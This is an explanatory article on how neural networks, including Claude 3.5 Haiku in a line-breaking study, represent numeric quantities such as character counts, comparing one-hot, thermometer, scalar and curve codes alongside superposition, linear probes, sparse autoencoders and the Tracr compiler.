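# How neural networks represent numeric quantities: one feature per value, one graded feature, or a curve in a few dimensions

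## How a network can hold a number

A neural network is a program that passes lists of numbers through a series of layers, and many of the things it has to track are quantities, such as a date, a price, the position of a word, or the length of a line. Some networks store a quantity in roughly the way a spreadsheet does, with one cell that holds 42 when the quantity is 42. A network can also treat every value as a separate item, or lay the values out along a curve. The choice affects how much room the quantity takes up and what the rest of the network can do with it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can follow, has studied all three possibilities.

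One such quantity is the number of characters on the current line. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) has to predict where their lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. In one prompt, the line width is 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it, that would bring the line to 51 characters, so the right prediction is a line break. If the word were "tin", the line would reach only 46 characters and the word would fit.

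A person can see at a glance how long a line of text is, but this is harder for a language model because it never receives characters. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token to an integer. The integer for "aluminum" doesn't show that the word has eight letters. So the network has to learn the length of every token, add up the lengths since the last line break, and store the total somewhere. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped their test texts at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so the total can be anything from 1 to 150.

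### Where the number sits and how the network reads it

The network has to store the total in an activation vector, the list of numbers it holds at one layer for one token. In a large model, this list has thousands of entries. The vector is a point in a space with one axis, or dimension, per entry. A direction is any arrow in that space, whether or not it runs along an axis.

Every layer of a language model reads from and adds to a main channel called the residual stream, whose individual axes have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple argument for this kind of space. If all the vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the inverse is built into the weights that come next, the model behaves exactly as before, although every entry has changed. A researcher who checks the entries one by one for the character count may therefore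 find nothing, even if the count lies along a single direction that isn't aligned with any axis.

Later layers can read slanted directions too. A unit in the next layer has a fixed list of weights $w$, one per dimension. It multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the activation vector $a$ and adds the products. This dot product, $w \cdot a$, is called a linear readout. If $w$ has length 1, it measures how far $a$ extends along $w$. With $a = (3, 4, 7)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the result is $1.8 + 3.2 = 5$. The 7 makes no difference because the third axis is at right angles to $w$.

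The unit then adds a constant, the bias, and applies a threshold function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the character count lies along $w$ at one unit of length per character. A ReLU unit with weights $w$ and bias $-40$ outputs 0 for every count up to 40, then 1 at 41 and 2 at 42, so it works as a crude detector of lines that are getting long.

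Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, relies on dot products too. An attention head applies one linear map to the activation vector at the current position and another to the vectors at earlier positions, then takes the dot product of the first result with each of the others. The larger the product, the more the head copies from that earlier position. This lets a model compare two quantities, and Gurnee and colleagues found heads that compare the current character count with the line width.

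### Features as directions

Since dot products are the cheapest way for a network to read anything, training may well put information where a dot product can reach it. That is one of the arguments Elhage and colleagues gave for the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form it holds that a network represents features, meaning properties of the input, as directions in activation space, and that the strength of a feature on a given input is how far the activation vector extends along its direction. If $W_1, W_2, \dots$ are the directions and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the strengths, then

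$$a = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Only this last step has to be linear. The network can use all of its nonlinear computation to work out from the text that a sentence is sarcastic, or that a line has 42 characters.

The current picture comes from the 2022 paper, though later research has qualified it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. The weak version is well supported but very hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

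The hypothesis has a more basic gap for quantities, because it doesn't specify what the features are. For the line with 42 characters, the network might have a single feature "characters" with direction $u$, so that the activation vector contains $42\,u$. Or it might have a separate feature for each of the 150 counts, so that the vector contains $1 \cdot u_{42}$, where $u_{42}$ is the direction for "42 characters". Both fit the equation above, since both multiply directions by strengths, but doubling the strength would change the count to 84 in the first case and only represent 42 more strongly in the second.

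Definitions of "feature" don't settle this either. Elhage and colleagues tentatively preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but it is unclear whether such a network would have a neuron for "characters", one for "42 characters", or both. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function from some subset of inputs to one or more numbers. Under this definition, the function that maps each integer token to its value is a single one-dimensional feature, while a code with a separate direction for each value is a mixture of smaller features that never occur together. The definition covers both arrangements, so experiments are needed to show which of them a model has.

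There is some disagreement about whether a feature is fully linear when its coordinate along a direction carries a value. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls these features "value-coding" and treats them as a possible exception to the stricter version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which scaling a feature scales its representation and two features together are represented by the sum of their representations.

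Whether a representation looks linear can depend on which features researchers test for. Lee and colleagues describe a model that learned to play the board game Othello and represents the board linearly, in terms of "my" and "your" pieces rather than black and white ones. Linear readouts trained to tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces reached 99% accuracy. Earlier ones trained to tell black from white had reached only 62–75%, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear representation.

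### More features than dimensions

Most features are sparse, meaning that they are absent most of the time. For example, a given token is unlikely to have anything to do with the Golden Gate Bridge or Othello. How sparse a quantity is depends on which features we use to describe it. In text with a fixed line width, a "characters" feature is present at practically every token, while an "exactly 42 characters" feature is present at a small fraction of them. Some components of a model do not seem to be sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) discusses components that are active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens, some of which track position.

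Sparsity lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

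Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, meaning that the readout of one picks up a false signal from the other. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), two neighbours are active together and each reads 1.31 instead of 1. If only one feature is active, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the remaining two read −0.81. A bias of −0.4 followed by a ReLU then removes everything but the true signal. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small negative bias also removes the false signals in much larger systems, provided that few enough features are active. The filter fails when too many are active. For example, if two features of the pentagon that are not neighbours are active, each reads 0.19, while the inactive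 feature between them picks up 0.31 from each and reads 0.62, so the same bias of −0.4 removes both true signals and keeps the false one.

A network can store features as a sum of directions without each one being recoverable by a simple dot product. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) formally distinguishes the first property, linear representation, from the second, linear accessibility.

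### Probes and dictionaries

Researchers have two main tools for finding out what an activation vector contains. One is the linear probe, which requires them to know what they are looking for. To probe for a character count, for example, they collect activation vectors from many tokens, label each with the true count, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot a + b$ predicts the count as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues did this with activations from near the start of Claude 3.5 Haiku and got an $R^2$ of 0.985, so the probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count.

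It is tempting to conclude that the model keeps the count on a single direction, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that this doesn't follow. Arithmetic shows why. Suppose that the model has 150 separate features, with directions $u_1, \dots, u_{150}$ of length 1 at right angles to each other, and that exactly one of them is active at a time, with strength 1. Now take the weight vector

$$w = 1\,u_1 + 2\,u_2 + \dots + 150\,u_{150}.$$

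The probe's dot product with $u_{42}$ is exactly 42, and likewise for every other count, so it scores a perfect $R^2$ of 1 on a model that has no graded "characters" feature. An accurate probe shows that a dot product can extract the information, but not how the model arranges the information or whether the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, as Lee and colleagues stress, one has to intervene by changing the representation and seeing whether the output changes to match.

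The other tool is the sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the model they are studying. An encoder computes a long list of nonnegative numbers $h$ from the activation vector $a$, each by a dot product and a threshold. A decoder then approximates $a$ as a sum of directions, $h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + \dots$ (usually plus a constant). Training penalises both reconstruction error and having many nonzero entries in $h$, so the autoencoder learns to represent each vector with a few directions from a large dictionary.

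A latent is one unit of such a dictionary, consisting of an encoder readout and its decoder direction. Papers often call latents "features", and some do so by definition. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, defines a feature in an autoencoder as the activation of a single latent neuron. This usage can cause confusion about quantities, because latents are part of the autoencoder and need not match the model's features one to one. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two terms for this reason in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, noting that a single feature may be split across several latents. Researchers also choose the number of latents before training the dictionary, so a bigger dictionary may have more latents for the character count even though the model is the same.

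### Three counts and three encodings

"How many features does the model use for this quantity?" can be a question about the number of features, the number of dimensions they occupy, or the number of features active at the same time. In the superposition picture, there are far more features than dimensions, and far fewer features are active at once than there are dimensions. Dictionaries give some idea of the scale, though they count latents rather than features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, chosen so that roughly 100 are active at once, for each layer of the small language model Gemma-2-2B.

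A network could represent the character count in three ways. A one-hot code has a separate feature for each of the 150 values, with exactly one active at a time, and it takes up 150 dimensions unless superposition packs the features into fewer. A scalar code has a single feature, and the position along its direction gives the count. A curve code places the 150 values in order along a curve in a subspace of a few dimensions, so the activation vector changes direction as the line of text gets longer.

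## One feature for each value

In a one-hot code for a quantity with $N$ possible values, the features are $x_1$ to $x_N$. When the value is $v$, $x_v$ is 1 and all the others are 0. For now, we assume that the features' directions, $u_1$ to $u_N$, have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

Giving each direction $u_i$ the weight $i$ recovers the value itself, and other weights work just as well for other functions. For any function $f$ of the value, take $w = f(1)\,u_1 + \dots + f(N)\,u_N$. Then

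$$w \cdot a = f(1)\,x_1 + \dots + f(N)\,x_N = f(v),$$

because $x_i$ is zero in every term except the one for $v$. So a single dot product can compute any function of the value, however irregular.

A readout can test for exactly 42 by putting weight 1 on $u_{42}$ and 0 on every other feature. It can test for even numbers by putting weight 1 on every even value and 0 on the rest. Its weights can also store a lookup table with no pattern, such as the number of letters in the English name of each count, with weight 8 for 41, 8 for 42 and 10 for 43. The table can store a vector for each value if the network uses one readout per entry of the vector. The first step of a language model uses a table like this to turn the integer for each token into an activation vector.

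### What the code costs

The number of features grows in proportion to the number of values. Representing line lengths of up to 300 characters would take 300 features, as would representing lengths of up to 150 characters in steps of half a character. *Visual Weather Temperature Prediction* (2018) uses a network to estimate the temperature from photographs, with 70 outputs, one for each whole degree from −20 to 49 °C. Covering the same range in half degrees would take 139 outputs.

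A one-hot code also doesn't represent which values are close together. The dot product of $u_{41}$ and $u_{42}$ is 0, and so is that of $u_{41}$ and $u_{142}$. Suppose a training step on a line with 41 characters corrects a readout. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adds some multiple $c$ of the input to the weights, so $w$ becomes $w + c\,u_{41}$. The output for 41 changes by $c$, but the output for 42 changes by $c\,(u_{41} \cdot u_{42}) = 0$. Apart from a shared bias, nothing that the readout learns about 41 carries over to 42. If no training text has a line of 151 characters, nothing in training would lead the network to develop a feature for 151, and even if it had one, a readout would have no trained weight for it.

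Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has the same problem when it uses a table with one entry per situation. In a lecture at the University of Alberta, Machado argues that the program has to generalise from similar situations, because the table takes up memory and the program may never meet the same situation twice.

Gurnee and colleagues add that giving each value its own direction, at right angles to all the others, would not be robust to estimation noise. If a network miscounted 42 as 43, its vector would have no component in the direction for 42, so a detector for 42 would output 0 instead of something slightly below 1.

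### Pairs of values

To predict line breaks, a network has to track the line width $k$ as well as the character count $c$. If each has its own one-hot code, there are 300 features, and a linear readout can compute any sum $f(c) + g(k)$. This includes the number of characters left, $k - c$. It doesn't include a test for whether the line is exactly full. Any readout $h(c,k)$ of this form satisfies

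$$h(41,41) + h(42,42) = h(41,42) + h(42,41),$$

since both sides contain the same four terms. But a test that outputs 1 for a full line and 0 otherwise would make the left side 2 and the right side 0.

To make every function of both quantities linearly readable, the network needs a feature for every pair of values, which is $150^2 = 22{,}500$ features. A third quantity with 150 values would bring the total to almost 3.4 million. A single ReLU unit can compute each pair feature. For example, a unit that adds the features for $c = 42$ and $k = 50$ and has a bias of −1 outputs 1 only when both are active.

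A given task may need far fewer pair features. For example, the 150 pairs with $c = k$ are enough for the test above. Attention can avoid pair features altogether, because it multiplies two activation vectors instead of adding up the entries of one. The attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues found compare the count at the current token with the width stored at an earlier line break, without a feature for each combination.

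### Thermometers, bins and digits

Several other codes use on-off features but give up some of the one-hot code's flexibility to use fewer features or to reflect the order of the values. The table compares them for values from 0 to 999. The last two columns give the number of features that switch on or off when the value changes, a simple measure of how much the network's representations of the two values differ.

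| Code | Features | Active at 42 | Changes from 42 to 43 | Changes from 42 to 142 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Thermometer | 999 | 42 | 1 | 100 |
| Bins of ten | 100 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Overlapping bins, three per value | 1,002 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Decimal digits | 30 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A thermometer code has one feature per threshold, and $t_i$ is 1 when the value is at least $i$. On a scale up to 5, for example, *nanoML for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) writes a reading of 3 as [1, 1, 1, 0, 0]. Every function is still linearly readable, because the difference $t_{42} - t_{43}$ is 1 only when the value is exactly 42. In general, with $f(0)$ as the bias,

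$$f(v) = f(0) + \sum_{i=1}^{999} \big(f(i) - f(i-1)\big)\,t_i.$$

To read the value itself, every weight is 1. To test for even numbers, the weights alternate between −1 and 1.

The thermometer code needs almost as many features as the one-hot code, but it keeps the values in order. *Learning from Hypervectors* (2023), a survey of ways to encode data as long vectors, calls this gradual similarity the code's key advantage. With this code, a training step on 41 changes the output for 42 exactly as much as it changes the output for 41, because all 41 features that are active at 41 are also active at 42. The same holds for 142 and 942, so the training step may affect more values than it should. The code also lacks the sparsity that superposition relies on, since 42 features are active at 42 and 900 at 900.

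Coarse bins use fewer features but are less precise. With bins of ten, 42 falls into the bin from 40 to 49, and a linear readout can compute any function that is constant within each bin. It can test for "at least 40" but not for "at least 42", and it can't distinguish even numbers from odd ones. Whatever the network learns about 41 applies fully to 42 and not at all to 39. Bins can also vary in width. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on a rule-learning framework that needs true-or-false inputs, compares thermometer codes with bins whose boundaries depend on how the training data are distributed.

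Overlapping bins soften these edges. *Implementing Online Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Neural Networks* describes a 2022 version in which each value activates $m$ neighbouring features, for a total of $N + m - 1$ features. With $m = 3$, 42 activates the features for 41, 42 and 43. It shares two of them with 43, one with 44 and none with 45, so part of what the network learns about 42 carries over to its closest neighbours. Every function is still linearly readable, but some need complicated weights. For example, a test for exactly 42 needs a pattern of positive and negative weights that extends to one end of the range to cancel the overlaps. *Visual Weather Temperature Prediction* also tries a smoother variant, which spreads each label over the neighbouring degrees in a bell curve.

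A digit code has ten features for each decimal place, so 30 features cover 0 to 999, and each extra place adds ten features and multiplies the range by ten. It represents 42 as 0 hundreds, 4 tens and 2 units. A linear readout can compute any sum of separate functions of the hundreds, tens and units digits, such as the value itself or whether it is even. It can't test for exactly 42, because its outputs for 42 and 53 must have the same sum as its outputs for 43 and 52. A single ReLU unit can do this by adding the three features that are active for 42 and subtracting 2, which gives 1 for 42 and 0 for every other number.

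Numbers that are close in value don't always have similar digits. As the table shows, 142 shares as many digits with 42 as 43 does, while 39 and 40 share only their hundreds digit. The same scheme works in base two, with one on-off feature per place. *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (2022) argues against binary numbers as inputs for one type of network because the highest bit of an eight-bit number carries a lot of information about the size of the value, while the lowest is close to noise. But only the lowest bit matters for testing whether the number is even.

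### Tracr, a compiler that uses both codes

Researchers have to work out a trained network's encoding from experiments, but in *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built networks whose encoding they chose themselves. Tracr is a compiler that translates programs directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language for tasks on sequences, such as sorting or reversing them.

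The compiler gives each variable in the program its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others. A categorical variable has one dimension per value, as in a one-hot code, while a numerical variable has a single dimension, as in a scalar code. The compiler needs a list of every value a categorical variable could take, so it works these out from the program in advance. This is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited.

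One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input, mostly as one-hot codes for the token and its position. A layer of ReLU units sets a numerical variable to 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages this variable over the tokens so far and writes the result into the last dimension.

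This kind of averaging needs a numerical variable. The average of the numbers 1 and 3 is 2, but the average of their one-hot vectors is half of $u_1$ plus half of $u_3$, which isn't the vector for 2. Tracr allows a head to copy a categorical variable only if the head attends to at most one token at a time.

Tracr requires categorical variables for selecting which tokens to attend to. Suppose a token with value $i$ should attend to a token with value $j$ whenever $j$ is at most $i$. Tracr builds a table with a 1 for every pair that meets this condition and a 0 for every other pair, and stores it in the attention head's weights. The one-hot vectors for $i$ and $j$ then select a single entry. This works for any condition on two values, including one with no pattern. The table has $N^2$ entries, but they are weights, so they take up no room in the residual stream.

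ReLU layers can take categorical or numerical inputs. For a categorical input, they work as a lookup table. For a numerical input, the first half of the layer divides the range into small buckets and the second half assigns an output to each bucket, so representing the variable in only one dimension outside the layer requires many units inside it. For a function of two categorical variables, the first half computes a feature for every pair of values.

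Compiled networks get wide quickly. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) uses Tracr on sequences of only four tokens, and its networks have 15 dimensions for copying a sequence, 37 for reversing it and 74 for swapping tokens. Width also affected the compiler's design. RASP lets a program combine two attention conditions with "and", which can involve four variables, but Tracr doesn't. A programmer can get around this by defining new variables whose values are pairs. Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate this, partly because each new variable needs a dimension for every combination of values. *ALTA* (2024), a later compiler, also gives each value its own entry, and its networks start with two layers that convert numerical variables to one-hot codes.

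### What happened under compression

Lindner and colleagues then added a matrix to compiled networks that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only this matrix, aiming to keep the final output and the output of every layer the same as in the original network.

The program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Lindner and colleagues found that, in a version with 8 dimensions, the learned matrix dropped the features for the irrelevant tokens a, b and c, mostly gave the important variables their own dimensions, and stored the one-hot features for position in overlapping directions. Only one position feature is active at a time, so they interfere with each other very little.

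Compressing a network compiled from a sorting program gave a more surprising result. The program counts how many tokens are no larger than the current one, which gives that token's position in the sorted sequence. An attention head then uses this target position to move the token there, so the compiled network stores the position as a one-hot code, with one dimension per position. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed network seems to store on a single dimension.

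A single number can be enough for this step. If the target position is $t$ and a head gives each position $j$ the score $t\,j - j^2/2$, the position $j = t$ gets the highest score. Tracr needs a one-hot code here because its tables can handle any condition, while a test for equality can work without one. The result is for one variable in one program, but the switch is notable because training penalised any departure from the original layer outputs.

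In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed Tracr networks with a slightly different method that adds a ReLU to filter out interference. They estimated the number of features in use from the activity of a sparse autoencoder's latents, giving less weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. By this measure, a network for reversing sequences used about 12 features, although its compiled version had 45 dimensions. A network for sorting used about 10 features. When they compressed either network to fewer dimensions than its estimated number of features, its performance got worse and eventually collapsed, and it showed no sign of superposition.

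This seems to conflict with the overlapping position features that Lindner and colleagues saw, but the programs, compression methods and measures were all different. Bereska and colleagues call their findings preliminary and suggest that the features in these tasks aren't sparse enough for superposition, which may be partly because the sequences are short. In a sequence of five tokens, each position feature is active a fifth of the time. A feature for one of 150 character counts is active far less often, so it should be easier to represent in superposition.

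## One graded feature for the whole range

In a scalar code, the activation vector contains $v\,u$, where $v$ is the value and $u$ is a fixed direction of length 1. The network can also shrink the range of the values or add a constant vector to their representations. The code takes one feature and one dimension, whether the quantity has 150 values or 15,000.

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses a looser definition, in which the vectors for any two values differ by a multiple of one fixed vector and larger values lie further along it. The spacing can be uneven, so the values 1, 2 and 3 could be at positions 0, 5 and 6. A network could still tell which of two values is larger, but no linear readout would return the value itself.

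A single attention head can write a scalar code. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy head that by default puts all its attention on the last line break, which adds nothing to the output. Each later token takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention and contributes a vector along $u$ whose length is the token's character count. The head's output is therefore $\alpha$ times the line's character count so far, along $u$. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the head works for up to 50 tokens and writes $0.84\,u$ after 42 characters.

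The equal steps depend on each token's share staying fixed, which real attention only approximates. The softmax function makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so each token's share shrinks as more tokens are added. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) analyse a single head that counts the spaces in a text. If the end-of-text marker gets $\gamma$ times the weight of one space, then $n$ spaces with no letters between them get a total share of $n/(n+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 10$, the share is 0.09 for 1 space, 0.5 for 10 and 0.91 for 100, so it rises with the count, but in smaller and smaller steps. Their proof implies that a linear readout can give every count up to 150 correctly after rounding only if $\gamma$ is above 5,550. The shares for all these counts are then below 0.03, where the steps are almost equal.

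### What a linear readout can compute

A readout with weights $w$ and bias $b$ outputs

$$w \cdot (v\,u) + b = (w \cdot u)\,v + b.$$

Since $w \cdot u$ is a single number, the output is always a linear function of the value, and training can only change its slope and intercept.

Representing each quantity along a straight line is enough to compute sums, differences and comparisons. Suppose the character count $c$ and the line width $k$ are represented along perpendicular unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$. A linear readout with weights $u_2 - u_1$ then gives $k - c$, the number of characters left, which is negative if the line is already too long.

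A linear readout can't test for exactly 42. Every straight-line function $f$ satisfies $f(41) + f(43) = 2f(42)$, but the test must output 1 at 42 and 0 at 41 and 43, which makes the left side 0 and the right side 2. A test for even numbers fails for the same reason, since it must give the same outputs at these three values.

A network can pick out an exact value by computing several readouts and choosing the one with the highest output. In the simplest form of the scheme used by Shaffy and colleagues, each candidate $i$ for a value $v$ gets the score $2iv - i^2$, which is double the score for target positions in the sorting example. This score equals $v^2 - (v-i)^2$, so it is highest when $i = v$. For a value of 42, the candidates 41, 42 and 43 score 1763, 1764 and 1763. A language model chooses its next token in a similar way, by comparing one score per token. The scheme needs a separate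 set of weights for each candidate, although they all read the same direction.

A graded feature also makes learning about one value affect the output for others. If a training step on a line with 41 characters adds a multiple $m$ of the input to the weights, the output for a value $v$ changes by $41\,m\,v$. The output for 42 changes by 2% more than the output for 41, and the output for 150 changes 3.7 times as much. The network therefore produces a usable output for 151 even if no line in the training data had that length, but training can't correct the output for one value without changing the others.

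### Three ReLU units make a bump

A layer of ReLU units removes the restriction to straight lines. To test for exactly 42, three units compute

$$\text{ReLU}(v - 41) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(v - 42) + \text{ReLU}(v - 43).$$

| Value | First term | Second term | Third term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 43 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 44 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 109 | −216 | 107 | 0 |

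The sum, plotted against the value, is a triangular bump that peaks at 42. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) calls this shape a hat function. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, gives the same construction with an adjustable width.

The bump for 43 combines $\text{ReLU}(v - 42)$, $\text{ReLU}(v - 43)$ and $\text{ReLU}(v - 44)$, and the bump for 42 also uses the first two. Because neighbouring bumps share units, bumps for all 150 counts take 150 units instead of 450. If the layer writes each bump to its own direction, it converts the scalar code into a one-hot code.

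Often the layer can compute the function it needs directly, without producing all the bumps. *The Transformer Cookbook* shows that $n + 1$ units can compute any function made of $n$ connected straight pieces, so the number of units needed depends on the number of bends. A test for "more than 40 characters" takes only two units, $\text{ReLU}(v - 40) - \text{ReLU}(v - 41)$. A test for even numbers bends at almost every value and takes about 150. As in Tracr, irregular functions of a scalar require more neurons.

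The scalar code is much more efficient for some functions of two quantities. To test whether a line is exactly full, a network can apply a single bump to $k - c$, which takes three units for all possible widths, whereas the same test needed 150 pair features with one-hot codes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a single transformer layer can test two scalars at the same position for equality.

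This works only if the stored value is accurate. A value of 42.5 sets the bumps for 42 and 43 to 0.5 each. If the network stores the counts on a range of length 1, the layer must magnify the value about 150 times to separate neighbouring counts, which magnifies any noise too.

### Why 150 values may not fit on one line

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single dimension can't represent the character count precisely enough. To decide whether the next word fits, the model has to distinguish neighbouring counts across the whole range. Since activations are noisy, neighbouring counts must be at least a distance $\delta$ apart. Distances along a line add up, so 150 counts need a length of at least $149\,\delta$. Either the vectors for high counts must be far longer than those for low counts, which causes problems for the rest of the transformer, or $\delta$ must be so small that noise makes neighbouring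 counts indistinguishable.

How serious this is depends on the amount of noise. Suppose the counts from 1 to 150 are spread evenly over a range of length 1, so that neighbours are $1/149 \approx 0.0067$ apart, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. That standard deviation equals about 1.5 characters, and rounding to the nearest count gives the right answer only 26% of the time. For 95% accuracy, neighbours would have to be about 0.039 apart. At that spacing, a range of length 1 fits only 26 values, and 150 values need a range of 5.8. A sixfold stretch may be manageable, but the required range grows in proportion to the noise, so ten times as much noise would require a range of 58.

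The problem disappears if the quantity has few values. With 15 values and the same noise, neighbours are 0.071 apart and rounding gives the right value more than 99.9% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about the number of characters left on the line, which has a smaller range than the character count and takes up a smaller subspace in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Many decisions also depend only on which of two numbers is larger, so precision matters only in close cases. In the earlier example, "tin" fits with 4 characters to spare and "aluminum" is 1 character too long. If the only error is noise of 1.5 characters in the count, the network is right about "tin" 99.9% of the time but about "aluminum" only 63% of the time. Line breaking involves close cases like this one, so it is reasonable to assume that neighbouring counts matter for this task. Still, the model doesn't separate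 neighbouring counts well at every stage. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to identify the exact count near the start of the model, the probes were typically off by 5 characters, although the representation gets sharper in later layers.

### What normalisation does to a line

Most transformers rescale the activation vector to a standard length before a layer uses it, a step called layer normalisation. If the vector were only $v\,u$, this would erase the value, because $42\,u$ and $142\,u$ would become the same vector. The value is preserved only because the vector has other components.

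Shaffy and colleagues show that with one fixed component at right angles to $u$, normalisation bends the line into an arc, and the value $v$ becomes the angle $\arctan(\omega v)$, where $\omega$ is the length of one step along $u$ divided by the length of the fixed component. Counts from zero upwards cover at most 90° of this arc, and a line that extends in both directions covers at most 180°, the limit that Gurnee and colleagues give. With $\omega = 1$, the count 1 is at 45°, while 149 and 150 are 0.0026° apart. That gap is widest when $\omega$ is about 1/150, but it is still only 0.19°.

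Shaffy and colleagues prove that, despite these small angles, a linear readout with large enough weights can recover every count up to a maximum $L$ after rounding. For a fixed number of dimensions, the required weight size grows as $L^{3/2}$, or as $L^{3/4}$ if the normalisation step also has trainable multipliers. Without normalisation it grows in proportion to $L$, so normalisation with these multipliers can help. But the proofs assume exact arithmetic, and large weights magnify noise along with the signal, so the results don't refute the resolution argument.

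In an experiment with 16 dimensions and counts up to 1,000, Shaffy and colleagues found that training a single linear readout packed all the counts into an arc of about 0.01°, where the steps between counts are almost equal. When they used one score per count instead, training spread the counts over about 97°. This method only requires the counts to be in the right order, but the smallest gap between the winning score and the next one fell from about $10^{-3}$ for counts up to 100 to about $10^{-6}$ for counts up to 1,000.

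Results from training are less encouraging than the proofs. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a standard one-layer transformer failed to learn a counting task, even when tested on data like its training data. The paper attributes this to both softmax attention and layer normalisation.

Hand-designed number encodings have the same limit. *xVal* (2023) represents every number in a text with a single vector multiplied by the number's value. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), xVal has to scale all its inputs to between −5 and 5 to keep normalisation from interfering, which severely limits its range and precision. Two other methods cover a wider range by using more than one direction. An extended version of xVal adds vectors that respond to numbers around 10 or 0.1, and *NuTime* (2023), a method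 for time series, embeds each number at nine scales from $10^{-4}$ to $10^4$.

### Matching two numbers with attention

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a single dimension is too restrictive for computation. If an attention head computes a vector from the current position that encodes only the count $c$, and a vector from the earlier position that encodes only the width $k$, their dot product is a multiple of $ck$. For a count of 42, widths of 40, 50 and 150 would score 1,680, 2,100 and 6,300. The widest line always scores highest, so the head can't use the score to detect that the count has almost reached the width.

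Adding constants to both numbers doesn't fix this. The score becomes $(\alpha c + \beta)(\gamma k + \delta)$, where the Greek letters are learned constants. For any given count, this is still a straight-line function of $k$, so its maximum is at one end of the range rather than at the width that matches the count. For example, the score $(c - 80)\,k$ is highest for the narrowest line when the count is below 80 and for the widest line when it is above 80.

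The score can peak at $k = c$ if the earlier position also stores $k^2$. As *The Transformer Cookbook* describes, the head can then use the same kind of score as before, $2ck - k^2$, which is at least 1 higher for a match than for any other width. But the points $(k, k^2)$ lie on a parabola in two dimensions, so the code for width is no longer purely scalar. Resolution is also a problem, because if the network shrinks the numbers to a range of length 1, the difference in score between a match and a width that is off by one falls from 1 to $1/149^2$, or about 0.00005.

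Another method combines a constant with normalisation. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) represents a number $v$ as the vector $(v, 1, -v, -1)$, scaled to length 1. The dot product for two numbers $q$ and $k$ is then

$$\frac{qk + 1}{\sqrt{(q^2 + 1)(k^2 + 1)}},$$

which equals 1 only if $q = k$. The constant keeps the line away from the origin and normalisation bends it into an arc, so the dot product measures the angle between two points on the arc.

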